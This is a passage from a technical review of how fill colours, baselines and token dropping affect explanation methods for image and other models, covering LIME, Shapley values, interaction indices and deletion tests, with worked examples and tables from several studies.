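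They repeated this with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or to the maximum. That gives black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta, or 28 pairs of colours. For each pair, they compared the sets A and B of the k highest-scoring patches using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two explanations share three of their top five patches, their lists contain seven different patches in total, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no patches in common to 1 for identical lists. The reported curves average this score over 10,000 ImageNet photographs and all 28 pairs.

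ResNet-50's explanations were almost as inconsistent as randomly generated ones. The similarity expected by chance rises with k, the number of patches in each list. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05, while two random halves of the image have a similarity of about 0.33. The results appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell exactly how far above chance ResNet-50 was.

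This disagreement in LIME rankings is in one respect stronger evidence than the prediction tests. A fill effect that depends only on the number of missing patches shifts all LIME scores equally, as it does Shapley values, so it does not change the ranking. The disagreement must come from effects that depend on which patches are missing, or from sampling error.

Sampling error could account for much of the disagreement between explanations made with different baseline colours. Suppose LIME keeps each patch with probability one half, and the logits scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 samples and 196 weights, each weight has a standard error of about 0.14. If the logit is 10 higher for the whole photograph than for the blank image, the average weight is only about 0.05. A few strong patches would stand out, but most of the ranking would be noise. Two runs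 with the same colour and fresh random masks could therefore disagree as well. Jain and colleagues do not describe repeating a run this way, which would have shown how much of the disagreement the colours caused.

All eight colours are extremes, and neither grey nor the dataset mean is among them, so the experiment doesn't compare black with mean fill, the choice that many users face. Explanations made with two moderate fills might agree better. But few photographs contain patches of pure cyan or magenta, so most of the disagreement probably doesn't come from patches that match the fill.

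### From LIME to Shapley values

If LIME keeps each patch with probability one half and gives all samples equal weight, its scores approach Banzhaf values as the number of samples grows. Some versions of LIME give more weight to samples that resemble the original image, but Jain and colleagues do not describe using such weights.

For one patch among 196, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 84 to 111 other patches. The Shapley value gives those sizes only 14% of the weight. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but weights a coalition S of n players by

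$$w(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

*OperatorSHAP* notes that this puts most of the weight on very small and very large coalitions. It also makes the fitted weights converge to Shapley values.

The eight-colour result therefore mostly describes images with about half their patches missing. At that level of masking, black squares already led ResNet-50 to predict mazes and crossword puzzles. A Shapley value also uses predictions on nearly complete images, where the fill covers little, and on nearly empty ones, where it covers almost everything. Shapley explanations made with different colours might therefore differ more or less than LIME explanations do.

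LIME and Shapley values both average the change in score from restoring a patch to a partly filled image, so a fill that alters those changes can alter either explanation. But the finding "almost as inconsistent as random" is about LIME with 1,000 samples, not Shapley values.

### Perfect agreement by construction

For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the explanations agreed perfectly for every pair of colours. Jain and colleagues point out that this follows from how the method works. The model never receives the fill colour, so all eight runs must return the same scores if they use the same random masks.

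This agreement does not show that the explanation is correct. A method that ignored the model and ranked patches from top left to bottom right would also agree with itself perfectly, and ResNet-50 explanations would too if everyone used black as the fill value. Token dropping usefully removes an arbitrary choice, but the model may still consistently respond badly to a short sequence of tokens.

A more demanding test would vary something that, unlike the fill colour, affects the transformer's scores and so could reveal disagreement between explanations. For example, researchers could compare explanations before and after fine-tuning on masked images, or with different rules for tokens that straddle the border of a removed region.

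The experiment also included ViT-S with painted pixels, where agreement isn't guaranteed. This is the fairer comparison with ResNet-50, because both networks receive the same eight colours. Jain and colleagues plot its curve but don't give values or discuss it. In their prediction tests, ViT-S with painted pixels was less biased than ResNet-50 and more biased than ViT-S with dropped tokens. Its explanations may also fall between the two, but the prediction tests can't establish that.

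### Gradient explanations and tabular data

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares baselines for Integrated Gradients on Inception V4, a convolutional network. The method follows a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

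All the pixels change together, so with a black baseline the network receives darkened versions of the whole photograph, without black squares or artificial edges. The method can still be sensitive to its baseline, through the factor in front of the integral and the network's response to faded photographs, but its results can't show how much harm patch-shaped fills do.

Explanations made with a constant baseline ignore pixels that match it, and the article tests several alternatives. One baseline gives every pixel the allowed value farthest from its own. No pixel can match this baseline, but it contains a lot of information about the original image. Explanations made with a blurred baseline still neglect smooth areas. Random noise can match a pixel by chance, so the method has to average over many draws. Averaging over training images uses realistic baselines but needs more samples to converge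 than using a single fixed image.

The article shows the resulting maps for four photographs, and some differ visibly. It doesn't calculate an overlap or a correlation, and it warns against choosing a baseline by eye. To illustrate the problem, it uses images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit. A network learned to rely on that corner and classified over 99% of the images correctly. An edge detector drew an attractive outline of the digit, although it had no access to the network. The gradient explanation, averaged over training images, correctly highlighted the corner.

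The article also removes the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measures how fast the correct class's logit falls. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most. Blur did equally well when the test also blurred the removed pixels. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. They used KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine, and Integrated Gradients and the related methods DeepLift and DeepSHAP to explain a small neural network. For each baseline, they replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

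Uniform noise is a strong baseline for photographs, but on tabular data it often did little or no better than a random ranking of features, as did the baseline farthest from the input. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-average baselines did better, though none was best in every case. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise produces implausible records when features have very different distributions. If so, a ranking of baselines on tabular data is a poor guide for images, and vice versa.

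Several of the baselines with good results may also be nearly the same baseline. Haug and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so a constant baseline of zero is the average record. They averaged the blurred results over 1,000 random feature orders because columns in a table have no natural neighbours. They also note that strong blurring approaches a constant.

Neither study directly measures how much the explanations agree. With the same inputs, model and replacement values, identical rankings must produce identical test results, so different results prove that the rankings differ. Rankings can also differ when the results are similar, because different features can matter equally.

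### Shapley maps of photographs

There is little direct evidence for Shapley values on photographs. Schut and colleagues write that little earlier work shows what Baseline Shapley produces on images, and they know of its use only on very small images or with ten samples. The main obstacle is computing time. They treat each colour channel of each pixel as a player, so a 224×224-pixel photograph has 150,528 players. Running ResNet-50 through a single random order of the players took almost 12 minutes. Their approximation restores the players in eight large groups and takes about a quarter of a second per order.

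They show five maps of a toucan that differ visibly, but report no rank correlation or overlap between them. Their removal test on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs gives indirect evidence about whether the rankings differ, because the result for a given photograph and replacement colour depends only on the ranking. The test replaces pixels from the highest score to the lowest and averages the class probability over the whole process.

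When the test replaced pixels with the dataset's mean colour, the average probability was 0.014 for maps made with that same colour as the baseline, 0.018 for noise, 0.027 for blur, 0.097 for white and 0.128 for black. Black and mean-colour baselines must therefore rank the pixels quite differently, even though papers call both of them "zero". When the test replaced pixels with black, the average was 0.011 for the black baseline and 0.090 for the mean colour, so the first result doesn't show that the mean colour is a better baseline.

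The similar scores for mean colour, noise and blur are only weak evidence that extreme colours exaggerate how much explanations usually differ between baselines, because different rankings can have similar scores.

Using patches would make a direct comparison require much less computation. Researchers could calculate the rank correlation between explanations made with different fills and compare it with the correlation between two runs using the same fill, which is needed to show how much disagreement comes from sampling alone.

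The comparison also depends on how the difference between explanations is measured. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide radar images into a target, its shadow and the surrounding clutter. Because the sum of the Shapley values varies with the baseline, model and class, they divide each value by the sum of the absolute values. This puts the values on a common scale but doesn't remove a constant shift. If three regions have values of 6, 2 and 1, their shares are 67%, 22% and 11%. Raising the blank image's score by 3 lowers each value by 1, and the shares become 83%, 17% and 0%. The shift doesn't affect measures based on ranking or correlation.

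### Accurate explanations that disagree

Two explanations can disagree completely without either containing an error. Take a model that scores how much brighter patch B is than patch A:

$$f=8\,(x_B-x_A)$$

Patch A is black (brightness 0) and patch B is mid-grey (brightness 0.5), so the score is 4. With a black baseline, A matches the fill and gets a Shapley value of 0, while B gets 4. A mid-grey baseline reverses these values because B then matches the fill. Both blank images score 0, and both explanations are exact. But the top-ranked patch is B in the first explanation and A in the second, so the Jaccard similarity of their top-ranked patches is 0.

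An estimator's accuracy under one baseline is separate from the agreement between explanations made with different baselines. *OperatorSHAP* measures both, for networks that predict physical fields rather than classify photographs. Its explainer is a neural network trained to output Shapley values directly. The baseline comparison includes Darcy flow, which models fluid moving through porous rock. Removed cells get either zero permeability or the rock sample's average permeability.

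The main accuracy score tests whether the Shapley values predict the model's output for 10,000 random coalitions:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}$$

Here v̄ is the average of v over those coalitions. A score of 1 means that adding up the values of the kept cells gives each coalition's score exactly. The coalitions' scores and the explanation come from the same baseline, so the test can't show whether another baseline would give a different map.

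For a second check, *OperatorSHAP* compares each map with a reference: Shapley values estimated from 300,000 model runs with the same baseline. These are the medians for Darcy flow with 1,024 cells, over 30 test inputs and three output locations for each:

| Measure | Zero baseline | Sample-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the trained explainer | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Explainer's correlation with the reference | 0.946 | 0.855 |
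| Integrated Gradients' correlation with the reference | 0.957 | 0.955 |

The R² changes little, although the explainer matches its reference less closely under the mean baseline. But the two reference maps have a median correlation of −0.24. In the other problem tested, where a substance spreads through a material that partly absorbs it, the median correlation is −0.02.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference between baselines for Darcy flow. Integrated Gradients doesn't sample coalitions, yet it correlates at about 0.96 with the reference under either baseline. Such high agreement would be unlikely if the references were mostly noise. The eight-colour LIME experiment has no comparable check.

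The maps differ for a physical reason. The zero-baseline map concentrates on cells around the chosen output location because plugging those cells would cut off the flow. With average permeability, fluid can pass through the removed cells, so contributions come from the whole field. Photographs have no exact equivalent, so −0.24 is not an estimate for image classifiers. But an image explainer could also have a very high R² with black fill and with mean fill, yet produce unrelated heatmaps for the two.

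Jain and colleagues attribute the low agreement for ResNet-50 to missingness bias, but explanations of the model that compares two patches also differ between baselines, and that model has no such bias. The main evidence for the bias is therefore their prediction tests.

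## Evidence on interactions between image regions

An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four scores, nearly all of them from partly filled images. But few researchers have measured how the fill changes interactions in photographs. The most developed argument comes from Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They use interactions to judge whether a baseline really removes a region, then train a baseline to do well by that standard.

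### Splitting a score into patterns

Their starting point is a quantity from game theory called the Harsanyi dividend. For a set S of regions it is

$$U_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For a single region, this is what the region adds to an empty picture. For a pair, it is the four-term difference Δᵢⱼ(∅) in an otherwise empty picture. For three regions, it is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the effects of the pairs and single regions among them.

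Ren and colleagues call a set with a non-negligible U_S a causal pattern. Their example is a bird's head, made up of the forehead, eyes and beak. The pattern adds U_S to the score only if all three regions are visible, so it works like a logical AND. The score of any coalition is the sum of the patterns whose regions are all visible:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}U_T$$

This equation holds for any game, even one with random scores, because it uses 2ⁿ patterns to describe 2ⁿ scores, so it doesn't show that the network contains a detector for birds' heads. The empirical claim is that nearly all the patterns are close to zero, and that fewer than 100 are usually enough to approximate the scores.

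The Shapley value divides each pattern's effect equally among its regions. The Shapley interaction index for a pair of regions sums the effects of all patterns that contain both, with each effect divided by one less than the number of regions in its pattern. A baseline that changes the patterns can therefore change both the Shapley value and the interaction index, though not necessarily by the same amount.

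### What a wrong baseline does to the patterns

A fill can fail to remove a pattern completely. If it only blurs the bird's forehead, some of the head's effect survives, and the decomposition assigns that part to the eyes and beak, as if the network had a separate pattern for those two. A fill can also create a pattern that the photograph doesn't contain. For example, painting the forehead, eyes and beak black may produce a black line that the network reacts to.

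The theorems in the paper cover only the incomplete removal of an existing pattern. They concern a function with a single pattern,

$$f(x)=w\prod_{j\in S}(x_j-\delta_j)$$

which is zero as soon as any xⱼ equals δⱼ. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the δⱼ as the correct baseline values. If m of the values are wrong, the same function can appear to contain up to 2ᵐ patterns.

Their worked example is f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), with the input x_p = 3 and x_q = 4:

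| Baseline for (p, q) | v(none) | v(p) | v(q) | v(both) | Shapley value of p | Shapley value of q | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 0.5w | 0.5w | w |
| (1, 1) | 2w | −2w | −w | w | −w | 0 | 6w |

For this function, the interaction equals w(x_p − b_p)(x_q − b_q), where b_p and b_q are the baseline values. Moving the baseline further from the input makes the interaction stronger, even though the function stays the same.

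Changing the baseline can alter interactions a lot while barely affecting Shapley values. Another of their functions is the product of five inputs, all equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, there is one pattern, each Shapley value is 0.2, and each pair has a Shapley interaction of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, there are 31 patterns of equal strength, each Shapley value is 0.194, and each pair has an interaction of 0.117. A heatmap can therefore look stable under two fill values even when the interactions are not.

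### Learning the baseline

Ideally, Ren and colleagues would choose the baseline that gives the fewest patterns above some threshold of strength. Counting them is impossible for an image with many regions. Wrong baselines break a large pattern into many smaller ones, though, so they penalise the small ones instead:

$$\min_b\;\sum_x\;\sum_{|S|\le k}\bigl|U_S(x\mid b)\bigr|$$

This still involves too many sets, so they use a further approximation. For each region i, they take the average change in score from restoring it when exactly m other regions are visible:

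$$\phi_i^{(m)}=\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This average contains only patterns with at most m + 1 regions. Averaging it over all m from 0 to n − 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. One version of the loss penalises the size of these averages for small m, using the log-odds of the correct class as the score. The other penalises the changes in individual coalitions, measured in the activations just before the final layer. Gradient descent on the loss adjusts the baseline values.

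For images, the loss penalises changes in the output from uncovering one more region when up to a fifth of the regions are visible. This is sensible if the network needs many regions together to recognise anything. But the fine-tuned ViT-Base of Covert and colleagues gained much of its score on ImageNette from nearly empty pictures. For such a network, the loss would favour a baseline that conceals how much the network can recognise from a few regions.

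Ren and colleagues tested how well different fills remove patterns, using 20 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided each image into an 8×8 grid and masked random squares. They added up the strengths of the patterns in the masked image, subtracted the sum for white noise, and divided the result by the sum for the original image. A low ratio means the fill removed existing patterns without adding many new ones.

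| Fill | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional average | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Mean fill has the lowest ratio of the four existing methods on MNIST and the highest on CIFAR-10, so these results are no reason to prefer it to zero fill in general. The learned baseline does best on both datasets, but it was trained to minimise a closely related quantity, an advantage the fine-tuned surrogates also had in the KL divergence test. An 8×8 grid has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, too many to sum in full, so these ratios must depend on some approximation.

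### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct baseline for a photograph, so Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions of variables that are either 0 or 1. In one example, the output contains the term x₄x₅, which is active only when both variables are 1, so the correct baseline for each is 0. They counted a learned baseline value as correct if it was within 0.5 of the correct one. Between 98.1% and 98.7% of the learned values met this criterion, depending on the loss and on whether training started from 0, 0.5 or 1.

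The method's answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 0.5, and the correct answers aren't evenly balanced. In three of the paper's printed examples, answering 0 every time would be right for 21 of 26 variables. On a second set of functions, from earlier work on detecting interactions, the method was right for 86.9% to 91.8% of the 61 variables (out of 92) whose answer the researchers could determine. Results were similar from different starting points, which is reassuring about the optimisation, at least on functions this small.

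They also compared Shapley values on sums and products of a few variables, counting a value as correct if it was within 0.01 of the answer. The learned baseline got every value right, zero fill 82.9%, mean fill 72.6%, and the conditional method of Frye and colleagues 66.0%. These percentages depend on what counts as the right answer. For example, one of the functions includes the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91), with x₅ equal to 1. The paper takes 0.91 as the baseline for x₅, so it counts 0.10 as the correct Shapley value. But the same term can be written as 1.15x₅ − 1.0465, which suggests a baseline of 0 and a Shapley value of 1.15. No experiment on the function's outputs could distinguish the two ways of writing it. The answer of 0.10 is correct only on the assumption that the best baseline is the one that gives the simplest formula.

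The choice of baseline also has a large effect on interactions. The interaction between x₄ and x₆ is −0.12 with the paper's baseline and −1.98 with a zero baseline. Each value is correct for the game its baseline defines. The same is true of the mean-fill Shapley value of 1.31 for another term, −2.62x₁, which reflects the difference between an input of 0 and an average of 0.5.

A test closer to images uses a decision tree built for MNIST and takes the reference Shapley values from the tree's structure. The accuracies were 93.0% for zero fill, 92.9% for mean fill, 93.4% for the baseline used in the SHAP software and 96.8% for the learned baseline. The gap is much smaller in this test, and the model is still a constructed tree, so the result provides little evidence about convolutional networks trained on photographs.

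### Whether fewer patterns mean a truer explanation

Some evidence supports using patterns as a measure of content. Ren and colleagues found that white noise triggers far fewer strong patterns than normal images do. A fill that leaves a great many strong patterns is probably flawed, but the fill that leaves the fewest doesn't necessarily give the most accurate explanation.

Redundant regions are a counterexample to the pattern criterion. Suppose a network scores 1 if it detects a snout or an ear, and 0 if it detects neither. A fill that hides both regions produces three patterns: +1 for the snout, +1 for the ear and −1 for the pair. If the fill instead hides the ear but leaves the snout recognisable, all four combinations of masked and unmasked regions score 1, and no patterns remain apart from the constant score of the empty picture. This fill is better by the pattern criterion, but it gives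 both regions a Shapley value of 0 and removes the −1 pattern that reflects their redundancy.

In the extreme case, the photograph is its own baseline. Masking then changes nothing, so again only the constant remains. A baseline shared by many photographs can't match all of them, so this failure is less likely. But the method also allows a separate baseline for each image, and then only the optimisation's starting point and early stopping could prevent the failure.

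An experiment on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network, raises a similar concern. Ren and colleagues initialised the baseline with the altered image and trained it with their loss. The baseline's distance from the unaltered image fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They interpret this as evidence that training removes the spurious patterns. Even if it does, a baseline close to the unaltered image doesn't represent the absence of that image's content.

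The practical loss can select the wrong fill even where counting patterns would select the right one, because it penalises only patterns that involve few regions. In the earlier example of a dog's ear and a piece of wall, one fill lowered the score by 3 only when it covered the wall beside the visible ear. The reference game has a single pattern, 6 for the ear. The distorted game produced by this fill has two patterns, 3 for the ear and 3 for the ear and wall together. A loss that penalises only single-region patterns is 6 for the reference game and 3 for the distorted one, so minimising it selects the distorted fill.

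The number of patterns also depends on the scale of the score. If two regions each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, they don't interact on that scale. But the probability is 0.50 with neither region visible, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is −0.28. The "simplest" baseline for the log-odds of a network may therefore not be the simplest for the probabilities of the same network.

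The criterion can reveal a poor fill value, but showing that a learned baseline is right requires independent evidence about what the network uses.

### Pairs of pixels in a vision transformer

In the 2024 version of their work, Singhvi and colleagues measured interactions between individual pixels on real images. The published version, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), reports only experiments on text and on speech, where silence replaces removed sound.

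The image experiments used vision transformers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-100, with 100 images from each dataset. They filled removed pixels with the mean of each colour channel. Attention masking couldn't have removed single pixels, because each token covers a whole patch. The results are therefore evidence of how a transformer responds to filled pixels, not to missing patches.

An image of each pixel's average interaction with nearby pixels resembled the original picture. Interactions were weak near the edge of an object and grew stronger further inside it. In a separate analysis that controlled for distance, edge pixels interacted most with nearby pixels in the object's foreground. All interactions weakened as the distance between pixels increased.

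Singhvi and colleagues suggest that a changed pixel near an edge blends in, while one in the middle of a region can change what that region appears to show. This is plausible, but it also describes an effect of the fill value, since a mean-coloured dot is conspicuous in smooth fur and much less so along an outline. The maps may therefore partly reflect where the replacement pixel stands out, as well as how the transformer combines the original pixels.

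They chose the mean over zero fill because it behaves more consistently across datasets. They describe the similarity of the two sets of results only in words and don't report a correlation between the interactions. Averages over many pixels can agree even when individual pairs don't. They rejected blur because the replacement for one pixel depends on its neighbours. This is a serious problem when the neighbour is the other pixel in the pair, because the blurred version of pixel i contains some of pixel j, so removing i doesn't leave a clean measurement of j.

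Their skunk photograph shows how a fill can produce an interaction in a single pair of pixels. Filling either pixel changed the prediction to mouse, and filling both changed it back to skunk. If the skunk probability were 0.8 for the original, 0.3 with either pixel filled and 0.8 with both filled, the interaction would be 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.0. The two pixels would appear to reinforce each other strongly, although filling both would leave the probability unchanged.

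That example has every other pixel in place, a case to which their interaction index gives hardly any weight. They use the Shapley–Taylor index, which favours small coalitions. For a pair among n players, the total weight on coalitions of s other players is

$$\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{n-1-s}{n-1}$$

About three-quarters of the weight falls on pictures with more than half of the other pixels missing. For a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-100 image, the nearly complete picture has a weight of about one in 524,000. If their estimator follows the standard definition, the averages mostly describe scattered pixels on a mean-coloured background. The skunk example demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how much it contributes to the reported scores.

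The index also discards the sign of the interaction. Singhvi and colleagues calculate an interaction for every output of the model and use the length of the resulting vector, so redundancy and reinforcement both give positive scores. As a result, a fill effect that depends only on the number of missing regions can change the ranking of pairs, which it could not do if the scores kept their signs. For example, suppose a model has one output and two pairs have signed interactions of −0.02 and +0.01. The first pair scores higher, at 0.02 against 0.01. If the fill effect adds 0.02 to both interactions, the scores become 0 and 0.03, and the second pair ranks first.

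### Interactions in molecules

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) tests several baselines for networks that predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The players are atoms. Absent atoms stay in the molecule's graph, but their features are replaced with the molecule's mean features, all zeros or all ones.

Their method fits a compact mathematical model to a sample of coalition scores, then computes Shapley values and interactions from that model. For molecules with at most 20 atoms, they could also evaluate every coalition and obtain exact answers. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional. These are the averages over 30 molecules per baseline:

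| Features of absent atoms | Cosine, Shapley values | Cosine, pair interactions | R² on unseen coalitions | Standard deviation of coalition scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule's mean | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.20 |
| Zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.24 |
| Ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.991 | 6.45 |

Heidari and Rabusseau conclude that the Shapley values are robust to the choice of baseline, but the table doesn't show how well explanations made with different baselines agree. Each row compares an estimate with the exact answer for the same baseline, as in the accuracy tests of *OperatorSHAP*, so the table shows how difficult the estimation is under each baseline.

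The row for ones has the highest R² but the lowest cosine for pairs, so a good overall fit isn't enough for interactions. When the scores vary by 6.45, an R² of 0.991 leaves errors with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, about three times the entire variation under mean fill. Errors of that size can easily hide small differences between four scores, but not the larger effects of single atoms.

A further experiment compared two ways of removing atoms within the same network, using 15 molecules with at most 14 atoms. Absent atoms were either given the mean features or deleted from the graph. The cosine for pair interactions was 0.991 with mean features and 0.886 with deletion, although the model fitted for deletion had more capacity. The paper's explanation is that deletion changes the paths along which the network passes information, which makes the scores less smooth.

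This resembles the choice between filling a patch and dropping its token, but only loosely, because deleting an atom can disconnect its neighbours from each other, while the remaining tokens in a standard vision transformer can still attend to one another directly. Each cosine is again measured against the exact answer for its own game. Mean features gave 0.868 in the baseline experiment and 0.991 here. The fill was the same, but the molecules were smaller and the sampling was designed for pairs, so a low score in either experiment can't be attributed to the fill alone.

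Since the exact values are available for these small molecules, a direct test of agreement would only require computing the correlation between the exact interactions under two baselines, or under filling and deletion, for the same molecules.

### Comparing a ResNet with a transformer

The published examples of interactions can't be used to determine whether transformers combine distant regions more than convolutional networks do. Kolpaczki and colleagues, for instance, explain ResNet-18 with superpixels and grey fill, and a vision transformer with groups of patches and what appear to be empty tokens. Any difference in the interactions could therefore come from the network, the removal method or the choice of players.

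Using the same players for both networks removes one of these problems. If the transformer really drops its tokens, the remaining difference for a pair of regions has two parts:

$$I^{\text{ResNet}}_{\text{grey}}-I^{\text{ViT}}_{\text{dropped}}=\bigl[I^{\text{ResNet}}_{\text{grey}}-I^{\text{ViT}}_{\text{grey}}\bigr]+\bigl[I^{\text{ViT}}_{\text{grey}}-I^{\text{ViT}}_{\text{dropped}}\bigr]$$

Separating the effect of the removal method from that of the network also requires measuring interactions in the transformer with grey fill, which has not been done. Suppose a pair of regions has an interaction of −0.4 in the ResNet and +0.1 in the transformer with dropped tokens. If the transformer gives −0.3 with grey fill, the removal method accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 gap, and if it gives +0.1, the removal method accounts for none of it. Jain and colleagues, who compared predictions rather than interactions,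 included a transformer with black fill and found that both the network and the removal method mattered.

The comparison is feasible for a small number of players. If a transformer cuts a 384×384-pixel image into 144 patches, a 4×4 grid gives 16 players of nine patches each. These players form 65,536 coalitions, so researchers can evaluate all of them and avoid sampling error. Each photograph would need three full sets of scores: the ResNet with grey fill, the transformer with the same grey fill, and the transformer with dropped tokens. All three should use the same class, interaction index and output scale.

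With 16 players, there are 120 pairs. If changing the transformer's removal method shifts all 120 interactions by a similar amount, the cause may be an effect that depends only on the number of missing regions. If it also changes their order, the positions of the missing regions matter. If the rank correlation between the two transformer conditions were low, any interpretation of individual pairs would have to account for the choice of mask.

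Using grey fill for both networks doesn't fully isolate the effect of architecture, because grey squares may affect the ResNet more than the transformer. It would help to repeat the comparison with several other fills and to train both networks on images with missing regions. A difference that persisted after that training would be harder to attribute to unfamiliar squares. The two networks should also have similar training data and accuracy, or a difference in what they learned could be mistaken for a difference in architecture.

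## Deletion tests and their dependence on the mask

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so researchers usually judge an explanation by removing the patches it ranks highest. A deletion test removes patches from the full image in rank order, highest first, until none remain. The classifier runs after every step, and the deletion score is the average probability it assigns to the class being explained. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early, so a lower score is better. An insertion test starts with every patch removed and restores them in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a higher score is better.

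For an image with 196 patches, a deletion test uses only 197 of the 2¹⁹⁶ coalitions. Correct Shapley values don't guarantee the best score. Suppose a visible collar adds 4 to the logit for "dog", and the snout and an ear add 6 only if both are visible. The Shapley values are 4 for the collar and 3 each for the snout and the ear. Removing the patches from highest to lowest value gives logits of 10, 6, 0 and 0, an average of 4. Removing the snout first and then the collar gives 10, 4, 0 and 0, an average of 3.5, which is a better score because lower is better in a deletion test.

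### Testing with the same mask

A deletion test also removes regions of the image, so it needs a mask. If it uses the same mask as the explanation, the test is partly circular.

The earlier example with f = 8(x_B − x_A) shows how. Patch A is black and patch B is mid-grey, so exact Shapley values rank B first with a black baseline and A first with a mid-grey one. These are the scores as the test removes neither patch, one patch and both:

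| Ranking | Test with black fill | Test with mid-grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| B first (black baseline) | 4, 0, 0 (average 1.33) | 4, 4, 0 (average 2.67) |
| A first (mid-grey baseline) | 4, 4, 0 (average 2.67) | 4, 0, 0 (average 1.33) |

In each deletion test, the explanation computed with the same fill as the test scores best. Schut and colleagues found the same pattern in their removal test on real photographs, with black and the mean colour as the fills.

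Deletion tests that use a third fill are still biased, because they favour explanations whose fill resembles the third one. Someone who has already chosen a definition of absence can test with the same mask as the explanation to check whether a fast estimator ranks the patches well under that definition, but the result can't justify the definition itself.

### Four masks on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) kept the explanations fixed and changed only the mask in the deletion test. Their network classifies MRI scans of a single breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer pretrained with DINOv3 processes each slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. They explained the network's predictions on 116 test scans with methods based on attention weights, gradients or both.

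The test removed 5% of the patches at a time. For three of the masks, it replaced them with a constant. The scans were normalised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Poolpol and colleagues used −10 as "black", +10 as "white" and, for the third constant, the lowest value in each scan. The fourth mask was attention masking. These are the deletion scores, averaged over the three classes:

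| Ranking | "Black" (−10) | Scan's minimum | "White" (+10) | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, the explanations score between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scores 0.355. With attention masking, the explanations score between 0.336 and 0.417, well below the random ranking's 0.512.

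The scores with black patches are close to what the test would give if the network's output did not depend on the scan. The network's three probabilities add up to 1, so if black patches produced the same three probabilities for every scan, the average over the classes would be one third, whatever the order of removal. This assumes that the test tracks each scan's probability for the class it is grouped under. The unmasked scan at the start of each curve would raise the score slightly above one third. The first few black patches therefore seem to have disrupted the network so badly that the order of the rest hardly mattered.

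Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the mask, but their table supports a weaker claim. Gradient Attention Rollout and GradCAM take the first two places with every mask, and HiResCAM is always last. The methods in between change order, but only by margins that are small compared with the confidence intervals. The mask mainly determines whether the test can distinguish the methods at all. Even the order under attention masking is a little uncertain, because another of their tables gives GMAR about 0.446 instead of 0.412, which would put it behind HiResCAM.

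The result is also weak evidence about ordinary black fill. After the usual ImageNet normalisation, a black pixel has a red value of −2.12. A value of −10 corresponds to a red intensity of −1.8 on a scale where black is 0 and full red is 1, so no photograph could contain it. The scan's own minimum is the closest equivalent of black in a photograph, and with that fill the test separates the methods from the random ranking almost as well as it does with attention masking.

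The study is also limited to one transformer, with an accuracy of 57%, and includes no convolutional network. None of its seven explanation methods computes Shapley values, and only five are included in the comparison of masks. Poolpol and colleagues respond to the concern about accuracy by arguing that an explanation should describe the model however good its predictions are. That is right in principle, but when a network's initial probabilities are lower, they have less room to fall in a deletion test.

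### Whether wider separation means a better test

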